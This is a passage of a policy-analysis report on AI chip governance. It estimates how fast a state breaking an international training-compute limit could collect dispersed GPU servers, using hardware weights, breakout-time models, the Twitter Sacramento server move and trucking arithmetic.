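# How Quickly Dispersed AI Chips Could Be Moved and Reassembled, Compared with Fissile Material and Centrifuge Cascades

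## Breakout time and the question of movable chips

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large training run needs thousands of them working together, so they are a natural target for an international limit on AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can share them so easily. Hardware is easier to control because outsiders can notice a large installation, a government can keep people away from it, and inspectors can measure what it contains. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists controlling the movement of AI hardware among the ways to use computing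 power for verification.

An agreement could cap the size of training runs but leave existing chips in place so that people can keep using the AI models they already have. This creates a breakout problem, because a state that abandons the limit can use those chips for a prohibited run without having to build a chip industry. If the agreement has dispersed the chips over many sites, the state probably has to gather them first. Dispersal gives more protection the longer that takes.

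### Chips, servers and training compute

A server is one chassis holding several accelerators, often eight. A rack is a cabinet that holds servers, or a single machine the size of a cabinet, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs. A cluster is a larger unit, defined more by networking than by location. Sastry and colleagues use the word for any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. In practice, developers keep most clusters inside one data center because communication over distance reduces efficiency.

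Chips differ in speed, so it helps to count them in a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 SXM accelerator, 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is a rate. Training compute is a total, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

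Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The upper limit is deliberately low; DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

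The same arithmetic applies to larger numbers of chips. The reference fleet in this example has 100,000 H100s in 12,500 eight-GPU servers, divided equally among sites. For different numbers of sites, the table gives the time that one site, working alone, would need for runs of 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP.

| H100s at each site | Servers at each site | Number of sites | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
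|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 6,250 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 800 | 100 | 125 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 10 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 1 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

These times are all based on 50 percent utilization. Scher and colleagues call that figure realistic but optimistic for 16 chips, and it is more optimistic for 100,000, so the times in the bottom rows are probably too short, but the differences between rows are still large enough to matter. Whether a site is "too small for a prohibited run" depends heavily on the agreement's compute limit. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the chips are split among 125 sites, each site would need four years to reach it. Under the draft's limit of 10^24, any one of those sites could finish a prohibited run in about two weeks without moving a single server, so splitting up the chips would achieve very little.

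### Breakout time

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear policy, where it means the time from a state's decision to break a limit until it has enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Turning that uranium into a working weapon takes further time. *AI Breakout Time* (2026), a forum post, applies the idea to AI and takes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as its model. That deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. This design is attractive because it ties the technical limits to the time other states need to notice and respond.

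For AI, breakout time is the time from the decision to break the limit until the prohibited model has been trained. *AI Breakout Time* recommends a target of at least two to three years, partly so that the true figure would still be above one year if the estimate were badly wrong. The post also treats the number of chips and the strength of the permitted models as partly interchangeable. A pause that permits a stronger model but allows each holder fewer chips could have about the same breakout time as one with a weaker model and twice the chips. These are one writer's judgments, with no calculation behind them, but they show that breakout time gets shorter as a state brings more chips together.

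Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with their own proposal. They write that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain behind them. If the chips stay in place, a state might move quickly and leave others little time to stop it. They accept this risk to preserve the use of existing AI models, so their proposal depends on others responding before a breakout succeeds. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough.

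The worry is greater if the stock of chips grows during the agreement. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while their stocks of computing power keep growing under inspection. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to building wooden structures next to a fire. The added compute could help with safety research, but if the deal collapsed, it would speed up the AI development the deal was meant to slow. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up from the AI Futures Project, repeats the objection, concedes that the restrained compute "could be quickly redirected", and suggests a variant that limits compute instead of algorithms.

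*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect by modeling a leading country and a follower six months behind, with compute doubling every six months. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader at the start of a pause, but only 5.74 months after two years, although the gap in capability has not changed. On Gan's assumptions, a voluntary agreement stops being supportable at month 18.9, when the time left for a response falls to 6.89 months. Gan presents these inputs as illustrative and does not estimate real national capabilities, but they give a sense of scale. If the window for a response is around half a year, an extra three months spent collecting chips would change the situation, while an extra three days would make little difference.

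Falling compute requirements have the same effect. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run that needs all 100,000 chips of the reference fleet today would need about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two, so a state would have fewer servers to collect. The draft restricts AI research partly to stop this trend. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold at which a policy stops being effective. A dispersal rule would have one too, since a site that is safely small under today's algorithms may be large enough for a dangerous run a few years later.

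### Dispersal and consolidation

Supervised chips can be held in a few facilities (consolidation) or at many separate sites, each too small for a prohibited run (dispersal). In either case, inspectors know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the simplest form of supervision, in which international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. This is easier at ten sites than at a thousand. But if a single site holds 100,000 H100s, a state could expel the inspectors and start a prohibited training run there without moving any chips.

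The draft by Scher and colleagues would consolidate AI chips, on the grounds that concentrated chips are easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. Its central rule requires each party to keep every "covered chip cluster" in declared, monitored facilities. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with more combined computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s, which is 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between separate chassis carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on the same task.

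Two eight-GPU H100 servers are therefore exactly at the limit, and the rule does not cover them. Three in the same building exceed it, as does one GB200 NVL72. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues expect that authorities could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find.

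Consolidation in this sense allows a large data center to stay where it is, under private ownership, as long as it accepts monitoring. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. The draft forbids a party from housing its chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and from splitting a cluster to get below 16 H100-equivalents. A dispersal regime would have to relax the limit on the number of sites while keeping every site under supervision.

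Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under a control regime. When chips are dispersed, no single site has enough capacity but the sites together do, so control has to extend to whatever could combine them.

A network could join dispersed chips without moving them. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, in which separate facilities work on one model over long-distance links, to let many data centers act as one, and they warn that pools of around 5,000 chips might combine for a large run. If that works well enough, geographic separation adds no delay. A possible safeguard is to restrict the bandwidth out of each site. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections among themselves, but their external link can carry only a chatbot's text, not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange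 during training. How fast a state could physically move its chips matters only if such limits hold or if long-distance training is too inefficient to be worth attempting.

### The prepared site and the parts of reassembly time

If the links between sites have too little bandwidth for a prohibited run and the state decides to bring the hardware together, the time this takes depends heavily on whether the receiving site is ready. A new data center needs a building, a power supply and cooling before it can run anything. Scher and colleagues note that even the lawful consolidation they propose could be slow, since the receiving facilities might need additional capacity first.

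The estimates here assume a prepared site, where power, cooling, switches and network cabling are already in place with enough capacity for every arriving server. The state still has to take the servers out of their racks, load them, carry them to the site, mount them in racks there, plug them in and test them.

The assumption isolates the delay that comes from distance and handling. Without it, construction would add months or years, far longer than transport takes, and that delay could be wrongly attributed to dispersal. A state that planned its breakout in advance could do the construction first. It might not even need to build, because an agreement that dispersed chips out of existing data centers would leave behind halls with power and cooling, and perhaps much of the cabling. The assumption favors the violator in one respect, because a site ready for 100,000 H100s has a conspicuous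 footprint and power supply, and other states might well ask what it was for. Inspectors who found it early would gain warning time that estimates of handling and transport don't include.

With the site prepared, breakout time reduces to reassembly time plus the time for the training run itself, apart from any overlap between them. Reassembly time has three parts:

- Disconnecting and loading covers shutting the servers down, detaching power, network and any cooling lines, removing the servers from the racks and putting them on a vehicle.
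- Carriage covers the journey by road or air, including transfers between vehicles.
- Reinstallation covers unloading, racking, plugging in and testing at the prepared site, up to the point where the servers work as one cluster.

For a single server these times simply add up. For a fleet they overlap, since crews can install the first arrivals while others are still loading the last departures. If N is the number of servers and r is the number that the slowest stage can handle in a day, then roughly:

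fleet reassembly time ≈ time for one server to pass through all three stages + N / r

For the reference fleet, the second term will probably account for most of the total. To keep that term to ten days, every stage would have to average 1,250 servers a day, or about 52 an hour around the clock. At 250 servers a day, it would be 50 days. Distance mainly affects the first term, so doubling a one-day drive adds only a day to the total if the state has enough trucks to maintain the same daily rate.

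Spreading the servers over more sites does not necessarily slow their removal, provided the state can find enough crews and vehicles. Crews at 125 sites can work in parallel, each disconnecting only 100 servers. At the destination, all 12,500 servers arrive at the same loading docks and the same technicians must reinstall them, so reinstallation may well be the bottleneck.

The state also does not have to wait until every server is installed. With the first 1,250, a tenth of the fleet, it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take those servers alone 117 days, so the speed at which the rest arrived would matter much more.

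## The size and weight of AI accelerators, servers and racks

How fast a state can gather its chips depends partly on what it chooses to carry. Crews could roll out whole racks, remove just the servers, or open the servers and take only the boards that hold the GPUs. Taking smaller units reduces the weight to transport but requires more equipment at the destination and more work from technicians at both ends.

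The figures here are for Nvidia machines. Google's TPU racks and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend chips, have different proportions of chips to frames, cabling and power equipment, so the ratios below do not apply to them.

### From chip to server

An accelerator package is a piece of silicon a few centimeters across, mounted with its memory on a small substrate. In an H100 SXM, the package sits on a module, a circuit board with its own power circuitry. Eight modules plug into a baseboard, which also holds the switch chips that carry data between the GPUs. The baseboard goes into a server along with CPUs, drives, network cards, fans and power supplies. Each stage adds weight but no computing capacity, because an H100 counts as one H100-equivalent whether it is a bare package or part of a server.

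The DGX H100 is Nvidia's own eight-GPU server. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives its mass as 130.45 kg and its size as 356 mm high, 482 mm wide and 897 mm deep. Nvidia ships one server to a pallet, in a corrugated box of 970 × 711 × 1,178 mm, and the loaded pallet weighs 191 kg. Packaging adds 46 percent to the mass and increases the volume about fivefold.

Other manufacturers make smaller and lighter eight-GPU servers. Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications* describes one that is 219 mm high and weighs about 90 kg with H100 or H200 GPUs and about 92 kg with the newer B200. The B200 has more than twice the 16-bit speed of an H100, yet switching to it adds only about 2 kg to this server, while the choice between two chassis for the same H100s makes a difference of about 40 kg.

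The Lenovo server also shows that an eight-GPU baseboard must weigh less than 90 kg. Newer hardware suggests a lower figure. Lenovo lists a compute tray from Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack at 29 kg, including four GPUs, two processors, cold plates, fans and network cards. Two trays, with eight GPUs in total, weigh 58 kg. The comparison is rough because the DGX H100 is air-cooled and needs bulky heatsinks, but 30 to 60 kg is a reasonable assumption for its baseboard. A single module would then weigh a few kilograms, and one person could carry it.

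### Rack-scale machines

According to Nvidia's *Hardware*, the GB200 NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, nine switch trays, power shelves, a metal bar that distributes power, and manifolds that carry liquid coolant to the trays. A backplane of copper cables connects all 72 GPUs through the switch trays. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives the rack's weight as 1.36 tonnes, and Supermicro lists its version at 2,236 mm high, 600 mm wide and 1,068 mm deep.

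The GB300 NVL72 has the same layout with newer B300 GPUs. HPE lists its version at about 3,300 pounds (1,500 kg), and Dell lists its own, which has a wider and deeper frame, at 1,590 kg (Dell, 2025). Both weights include coolant. The two racks hold the same number of GPUs, so the extra 90 kg or so is presumably frame and supporting equipment.

Converting these racks to H100-equivalents requires some care. Lenovo lists 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each B300, but that figure assumes structural sparsity, a mode that saves work by skipping zeros when a model's weights follow a fixed pattern. The 989 trillion operations that define an H100-equivalent do not include this saving. Without it the B300's rate is 2,500 trillion, so:

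72 GPUs × 2,500 ÷ 989 ≈ 182 H100-equivalents

The GPUs in the GB200 version have about the same 16-bit speed, so this rack is also worth roughly 180 H100s. Dividing the advertised figure by 989 gives twice as many.

Nvidia also sells the B300 in a conventional eight-GPU server, the DGX B300. Nvidia lists its mass as 168 kg, or 207.6 kg packaged, and its training speed as 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That speed is close to Lenovo's 8-bit figure, which suggests that Nvidia's figure also assumes sparsity. If it does, and if 16-bit arithmetic runs at half the 8-bit rate, the server has the computing power of about 18 H100s.

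The newest Nvidia rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, again has 72 GPUs. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* puts its weight at about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes) and its training speed at 2.5 quintillion 4-bit operations a second. An H100 has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, so this speed does not convert directly into H100-equivalents. For a rougher comparison, Nvidia projects in its datasheet that training a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month would take a quarter as many GPUs with Vera Rubin as with the GB200 rack. Since both racks hold 72 GPUs and the Vera Rubin rack is a third heavier, the racks needed would have a third of the total mass. This is a manufacturer's forecast for one favorable kind of model, and other training runs may gain less.

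### Capacity per tonne

The table gives dimensions as height × width × depth. The H100-equivalents all use 16-bit rates without sparsity.

| Unit | Mass (kg) | Dimensions (mm) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 server | 130 | 356 × 482 × 897 | 8 | 61 |
| DGX H100 on its pallet | 191 | 970 × 711 × 1,178 | 8 | 42 |
| Lenovo server with eight H100s | 90 | 219 × 447 × 942 | 8 | 89 |
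| DGX B300 server | 168 | 442 × 483 × 904 | 18 | 108 |
| DGX B300, packaged | 208 | 1,065 × 711 × 1,178 | 18 | 88 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 1,360 | 2,236 × 600 × 1,068 | about 180 | about 130 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack, HPE | 1,500 | 2,495 × 600 × 1,068 | 182 | 122 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack, Dell | 1,590 | 2,286 × 750 × 1,200 | 182 | 114 |
| One GB300 compute tray | 29 | 44 × 438 × 766 | 10 | 349 |

A complete GB300 rack carries about twice as much computing capacity per tonne as a bare DGX H100, and about a third more than the compact Lenovo server. Both comparisons understate the GB300's advantage, because the rack's mass includes the cabinet, the power conversion and the switches that connect its GPUs. A DGX H100 also needs a cabinet. Nvidia recommends four servers to a rack, and if the empty rack weighs 185 kg, as Lenovo's does, the loaded rack weighs about 707 kg and holds 32 H100s. That is 45 H100-equivalents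 per tonne, so a GB300 rack carries about 2.7 times as much capacity per tonne as a rack of DGX H100s.

Memory per tonne has risen by a similar factor, which matters because the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues covers memory as well as speed. Nvidia lists 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in a DGX H100, or 4.9 terabytes per tonne of bare server. Dell gives 288 gigabytes per GPU for the GB300, so a rack has 20.7 terabytes, or about 14 terabytes per tonne in HPE's version.

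Measured in H100-equivalents, capacity per tonne fell slightly from the GB200 rack to the GB300 rack, because the B300 is no faster at 16-bit arithmetic and its rack is heavier. This measure leaves out improvements in memory and 4-bit arithmetic, so it understates what the newer rack can do, especially for running trained models.

### The reference fleet on pallets and in racks

The 12,500 servers of the reference fleet weigh about 2,390 tonnes at 191 kg per pallet, and their boxes take up about 10,200 cubic meters. The pallets would cover roughly 10,500 square meters in a single layer, about one and a half soccer fields. This load excludes the network switches and cables that would come with a commercial delivery, because a prepared site already has them.

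The next table compares this with other ways to carry the same computing capacity.

| What the state carries | Units | Mass (tonnes) | Volume (cubic meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 servers on pallets | 12,500 | 2,390 | 10,200 |
| DGX H100 servers without packaging | 12,500 | 1,630 | 1,900 |
| DGX B300 servers, packaged | 5,500 | 1,140 | 4,900 |
| GB300 NVL72 racks (HPE), uncrated | 550 | 820 | 880 |
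| GB300 compute trays only, unpackaged | 9,900 | 290 | 145 |

With GB300 racks, the state would have to move 550 racks instead of 12,500 H100 servers, and the racks would weigh about half as much in total as the unpackaged servers. On the Vera Rubin projection, the equivalent would be about 140 racks weighing 250 tonnes in total.

Much of the volume in the top row is empty space and cardboard. A state in a hurry could wrap its servers in blankets and stack them on shelves, which would greatly reduce the volume but risk damaging machines it cannot easily replace. The load would still take up more space than the unpackaged volume of the servers, because any crew would leave gaps between them.

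The change is also large at a single site. If the reference fleet were spread over 125 sites, each would have 100 servers weighing about 19 tonnes on their pallets. Eighty GB300 compute trays would provide the same capacity and weigh 2.3 tonnes. Two of these trays, weighing 58 kg together, have more capacity than the draft's limit of 16 H100s.

### Heavier units and liquid cooling

A GB300 rack provides more capacity per tonne than a DGX H100, but it is harder to move. Two or more people with a small lift can move a DGX H100, and a pallet jack can move one in its box. A GB300 rack weighs as much as a car but stands on a much smaller area. HPE's version puts about 2.3 tonnes on each square meter of floor, ten times as much as a DGX H100 pallet, and is nearly 2.5 meters tall. Doorways, elevators and raised floors that can easily accommodate a boxed server might not accommodate the rack. HPE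 sells a special ramp for unloading racks of this type from their crates.

Liquid cooling also complicates a move. Lenovo ships its GB300 rack with pressurized nitrogen in the cooling system instead of water, which lets the rack tolerate temperatures from −40 to 70 °C when switched off. With deionized water inside, the lower limit rises to 5 °C, so a crew that left the water in to save time could ruin the rack in freezing weather. Lenovo expects customers to have servicing equipment on hand, including an air compressor, a pump, a spill kit and two 30-liter coolant tanks. This equipment is ordinary, but a crew trained on air-cooled servers would probably need to obtain it and practice using it.

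The receiving hall must also have enough power and the right cooling for the hardware. Four DGX H100 servers draw up to 40.8 kilowatts and are air-cooled. A GB300 rack draws about 132 kilowatts and needs a coolant loop. In HPE's design, one cooling distribution unit, which passes heat from the racks to the building's water supply, serves at most eight racks, so 550 racks would need at least 69 units. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies 227 kilowatts of cooling for a Vera Rubin rack. A hall that once held H100s is therefore ready for H100s, but would need a good deal of plumbing and electrical work before it could take newer racks.

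### Moving trays instead of racks

The rack is heavy, but it can be taken apart. Eighteen compute trays at 29 kg each weigh 522 kg, about a third of the mass of HPE's rack. The rest is the frame, switch trays, power shelves, manifolds, cabling and coolant, none of which contains an accelerator. If matching racks were already at the destination, the state could move only the compute trays. It would then carry about 290 tonnes instead of 820, in pieces that two people can lift.

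Nvidia and its partners have designed the trays to come out easily because data centers need to repair them. Each tray's power, coolant and GPU connections are at the back of the rack. Lenovo says technicians can service trays without draining the coolant, though it calls for a mechanical lift when one person services the rack alone. It also sells spare trays in individual packaging, so shipping them separately is already normal practice. Nvidia says its newer Vera Rubin trays have no internal cables or hoses, and that the circuit board replacing the cables makes assembly faster.

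Besides slots of the right size, the receiving racks would need to supply the trays with power and coolant. For the GPUs to work together as one group of 72, the racks would also need switch trays and a copper backplane. If the state also had to bring the switch trays, which weigh 17 kg each and come nine to a rack, the load would rise to about 370 tonnes. Without the switch trays, the GPUs could still communicate through each tray's network cards, but much more slowly.

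### Moving baseboards instead of servers

Applying the same idea to the reference fleet would mean taking only the GPU baseboards from each server. At the assumed 30 to 60 kg a board, 12,500 boards would weigh between 375 and 750 tonnes, compared with 1,630 tonnes for the bare servers. This would cut the weight by more than half but probably save little time.

The DGX H100 is not designed for routine removal of its GPU board. Nvidia describes separate GPU and motherboard trays inside the chassis. The network cards sit on another board that connects the processors to the GPU tray, and cables run from the cards to the ports at the back. A crew would have to shut down the server, open it, disconnect the GPU board, remove it with its heatsinks and protect the exposed connectors. At the destination, another crew would reverse these steps, and each board would need a chassis of the same model with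 compatible firmware. Moving the whole server avoids this work and keeps together components that already run as a unit. The newer DGX B300 makes removal easier because its GPU and motherboard trays slide on rails and the main network cards sit in the GPU tray.

Moving only the baseboards becomes more attractive if the state has prepared in advance. It could buy and install 12,500 chassis without GPUs, and a rule that counts AI chips would not count them. It could also test their processors, power supplies and network connections before the breakout began, which would leave less reinstallation work to do afterwards. But there are few innocent reasons to fill a hall with GPU servers that have no GPUs.

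For most states, moving the reference fleet as whole servers is more plausible than removing the parts from their chassis. Ordinary warehouse equipment can move a server, which weighs 130 kg, or 191 kg on a pallet, and leaving the chassis behind would help significantly only if vehicles were scarce. Rack-scale machines are designed so that their trays come out quickly, and the trays together weigh a third as much as the racks, so a state with empty racks waiting would have little reason to move full ones.

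## Disconnecting servers and carrying them by road or air

Companies and universities move server rooms fairly often, and each move usually takes months. Much of that time goes into protecting customers, data and the machines. A state gathering chips for a prohibited training run would share only some of those concerns, so its pace would depend on which precautions it could do without.

### From running server to loading dock

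In an orderly move, operators stop the jobs on each server, save the results and shut the machine down before unplugging it. Cutting the power without these steps loses unsaved work but usually doesn't damage the hardware. Businesses also wipe the drives before servers leave the building, in case any are lost in transit. A state moving its own machines to its own site can skip the wiping, and may well want to keep the models and data on the drives.

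The crew must then unplug the cables. Each Nvidia DGX H100 has network cables as well as power cords for its six power supplies. Careful movers label every cable and photograph the connections. Royal Moving Co.'s *Data Center Moving* warns that reconnecting undocumented cables can take days of troubleshooting, though the company sells this service and its warning mainly applies to customers who reuse their old cabling. A prepared site has its own cables, so a hurried crew could leave the old ones behind.

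The reference fleet is air-cooled and has no coolant to drain, but newer liquid-cooled racks require draining as a separate job. The Open Compute Project's *Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper* explains that their coolant circuit is separate from the building's water, so a crew can empty the racks without shutting off the building supply. Lenovo's *Remove compute tray* lists separate kits for draining a tray, refilling it with coolant and supplying it with nitrogen. Coolant left in the racks can leak onto the electronics or freeze in the pipes. Chen, drawing on experience at Meta, writes in *The Complexities of Shipping Liquid Cooling AI Systems* that people often overlook these shipping hazards, including the coolant's expansion and its effect on other materials.

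Careless handling of the nitrogen can delay reassembly. Nvidia ships the liquid-cooled modules of its Spectrum-6 network switches with nitrogen inside at slightly above atmospheric pressure. If the pressure has fallen below 1 psi, a technician has to refill the module to 50 psi, wait 12 hours and check that it still holds at least 48 psi. Technicians can test many modules at once, so this would probably delay a fleet by about half a day.

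Removing the servers from the racks is the heaviest work. Lenovo's *Install the server to rail* calls for two people and a lift that can bear 181 kg to install one of its heavy servers, and removal needs much the same. Four strong people could probably carry a 130 kg DGX H100 without a lift, but if they dropped it they would lose about $250,000 of GPUs at 2025 prices.

The crew could also roll out the whole rack, which avoids unracking the servers and racking them again at the destination. IBM's *Moving a rack cabinet* assigns three or four people to a rack of 142 to 227 kg and has them strap it to a pallet with its casters off the surface, but a rack with four DGX H100s weighs about 700 kg. IBM's *Rack safety* advises removing equipment from the upper positions before the move, because a full rack is less stable. A crew that leaves everything in place could tip the rack on a ramp or break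 a caster. The risk is smaller if the owner followed Nvidia's *White Space Infrastructure*, which recommends mounting heavy servers near the bottom.

Hurried movers are most likely to skimp on packing. Few data centers keep thousands of empty boxes, so the state would have to order packaging in advance or use blankets and straps. Vibration can destroy spinning hard drives, according to Royal Moving Co. Solid-state drives, which the DGX H100 uses, tolerate it better. A hard jolt might loosen a heatsink or crack a connector, and nobody would notice until technicians switched the server on.

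The state can accept some breakage. If 5 percent of the reference fleet arrived broken, 95,000 H100s would remain, and a 10^26 FLOP run that takes the full fleet 12 days would take about 15 hours longer. The technicians would still have to find the faulty machines, because one slow GPU can delay an entire training job, as Meta (2025) learned when it began training large language models.

### Twitter's Sacramento move

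The best-documented hurried server move took place at a Sacramento data center in December 2022, two months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Walter Isaacson describes it in his biography of Musk, and Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story* quotes the published excerpt at length. Twitter was paying about $100 million a year for the site, which belonged to NTT. Musk gave an infrastructure manager 90 days to move the servers to Portland, Oregon, some 900 km away, after she told him that a safe move would take six to nine months. She said that Sacramento still had to serve traffic and that the rooms in Portland needed upgrades to handle the racks and their power demand.

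The next evening, on a flight to Texas, Musk's cousin James suggested that they move the servers themselves, and Musk had the plane turn back to Sacramento. Twitter's vault there held about 5,200 racks of 30 computers each. A full rack was eight feet tall and weighed about 2,500 pounds (1,130 kg). An employee said that one set of contractors would have to lift the floor panels and another disconnect the power cables and earthquake rods underneath. Musk pried up a panel with his security guard's pocket knife, crawled under the floor and pulled the plugs.

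The move began in earnest on Christmas Eve. Business Insider's *Elon Musk spent Christmas Eve moving servers* (2023) recounts that Musk called in people from his other companies, who found a semi-truck, moving vans and tools. The crew rolled the racks out without crates or padding and tied them down with store-bought straps. When four racks were on the truck, NTT's management told the crew to stop, and one executive warned that some floors could not take more than 500 pounds. Musk replied that a 2,000-pound rack on four wheels puts only 500 pounds on each wheel. Isaacson puts the weight of a rack at 2,500 pounds, which works out to 625 pounds per wheel.

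The crew ignored the order. James Musk found a moving company on Yelp that charged a tenth of what NTT's preferred contractors did, and he offered the workers a dollar for every additional rack. The drives held user data, and nobody had wiped them. By the time James learned that the drives should have been wiped, the racks were unplugged, and the wiping software did not work anyway. The crew padlocked the trucks and tracked the load with Apple AirTags.

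They moved more than 700 racks in three days. By the end of the week they had used every available truck in Sacramento, according to Business Insider, and X's own infrastructure team moved the remaining racks in January. The complete exit involved 5,200 racks and 148,000 servers and freed 48 megawatts of capacity, according to a later post by X's engineers quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *X/Twitter claims $100m in annual savings after exiting Sacramento data center*. The three-day move therefore covered about 13 percent of the racks.

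Twitter had a severe outage a few days later. Futurism's *Elon Musk Frantically Moved Twitter Servers Himself, Eventually Realized His Mistake* quotes Isaacson as writing that the service was unstable for two months. Isaacson also connects the move to the failures during Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign launch on the platform. Gordon's *Elon Musk reveals the ‘biggest crisis’ he’s faced in his 6 months* (2023) reports that Musk, in a BBC interview in April 2023, called the shutdown "quite catastrophic" and said Twitter had rushed to restore what it lost. Musk had already told Isaacson that the whole shutdown was a mistake. He had believed the other data centers could take over, but Twitter's software contained 70,000 hard-coded references to Sacramento.

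Musk's explanation for the outages concerns software, so they do not prove that hurried moves ruin hardware. Twitter removed machines that a live service still depended on. A state collecting servers for a new training run would lose whatever those servers had been doing, and its AI services might go down, but the run itself would not depend on the old sites. The state would also have finished upgrading the destination, which was one of the two reasons for the manager's estimate of six to nine months. James Musk said that all the trucks reached Portland safely, but that does not establish how many of the computers worked when plugged in.

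The Sacramento racks held ordinary servers, which are lighter and cheaper than GPU servers and do not have to work together as closely, but the pace of the move is still informative. Seven hundred racks at 1,130 kg each weigh about 790 tonnes, a third of the weight of the reference fleet on its pallets. At the same daily tonnage, the crew would have cleared the whole fleet in nine days. If the servers stayed in their racks, four to a rack, the crew would have to roll out 3,125 racks, which would take 13 days at the Sacramento rate of about 233 a day. Both estimates are for a single building and an untrained crew that had made no preparations.

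### Recent moves of GPU clusters and supercomputers

In the past two years, moving AI and research computers has taken anywhere from a day to several months, and the computers' weight explains little of the difference.

The fastest move was by Hyperstack, a cloud company that rents out GPUs. According to Hyperstack's *US-1 H100s Cluster Relocation* (2025), the company shut down all the H100 servers in one of its American data centers at 14:00 UTC on October 22, 2025, and reported the move complete exactly 24 hours later. It did not say how many servers it moved or how far, and they may only have gone to another hall nearby. But the servers used the same type of chip as the reference fleet, and the company was confident enough to promise customers a week in advance that the outage would last one day.

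The University at Buffalo moved 30 racks of its research cluster to an outside data center in five batches between August and November 2025. The university's *Data Center Expansion Schedule* lists most of the racks as due back in service by the end of the day after they went offline. At that rate, five batches back to back would have taken about ten days, but the move took 12 weeks because the university wanted to keep part of the cluster available to researchers at all times. Staff had also been preparing since the start of the year, and the university's *Data Center Infrastructure Improvement* called for the destination's network to be tested and running before any rack arrived, which makes this a move to a prepared site in the terms used here.

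Carleton University in Canada faced the same choice with 55 servers. According to *Moving the Cloud in Winter*, its staff estimated that they could shut everything down and move it in a day, with one or two days of downtime if all went well. If several servers or one important machine failed to restart, the outage could last days or weeks. The university took the slower route and kept its service running. A few failed servers would matter less to a state with 12,500 interchangeable ones, since the others could do their work.

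Some moves were slow even with a full shutdown. A mathematics institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences scheduled 25 days offline to move a cluster between server rooms, and warned that several machines might stay down into October (INM RAS, *Cluster shutdown on September 5–30, 2025*, 2025). The ATLAS experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, needed months to move 1,664 servers a short distance across the French border, though they weighed only a little over 12 tonnes, less than one truckload. The ATLAS Experiment's *ATLAS High-Level Trigger farm settles into new home at LHC Point 8* describes crane operations at several sites and the laying of about 9 km of network cable at the new one. The drive can have taken only a tiny part of those months.

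Meta provides the only example on the scale of the reference fleet, although the racks it removed were mostly not AI hardware. To make room for a cluster of 129,000 H100s, it emptied five data centers that were serving live traffic, and finished the whole project in what Meta calls a matter of months. *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes a Meta vice president, Yee Jiun Song, describing the work at a conference. To move thousands of racks, Meta redesigned the loading docks, built robots to move the 1,000-pound racks and devised packaging that needs no crates. Musk's crew also did without crates, but Meta engineered a substitute first. The project also included rebuilding the network and digging trenches between the buildings, so its duration is an upper limit on the time Meta needed to remove the old racks.

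### Truckloads and flights

A standard 53-foot American trailer is about 16 meters long, 2.5 meters wide and 2.7 meters high inside, and can carry around 20 tonnes. The boxed DGX H100s measure 711 by 1,178 mm on the floor, so they fit two abreast in 22 rows:

44 servers × 191 kg ≈ 8.4 tonnes

12,500 servers ÷ 44 ≈ 285 loads

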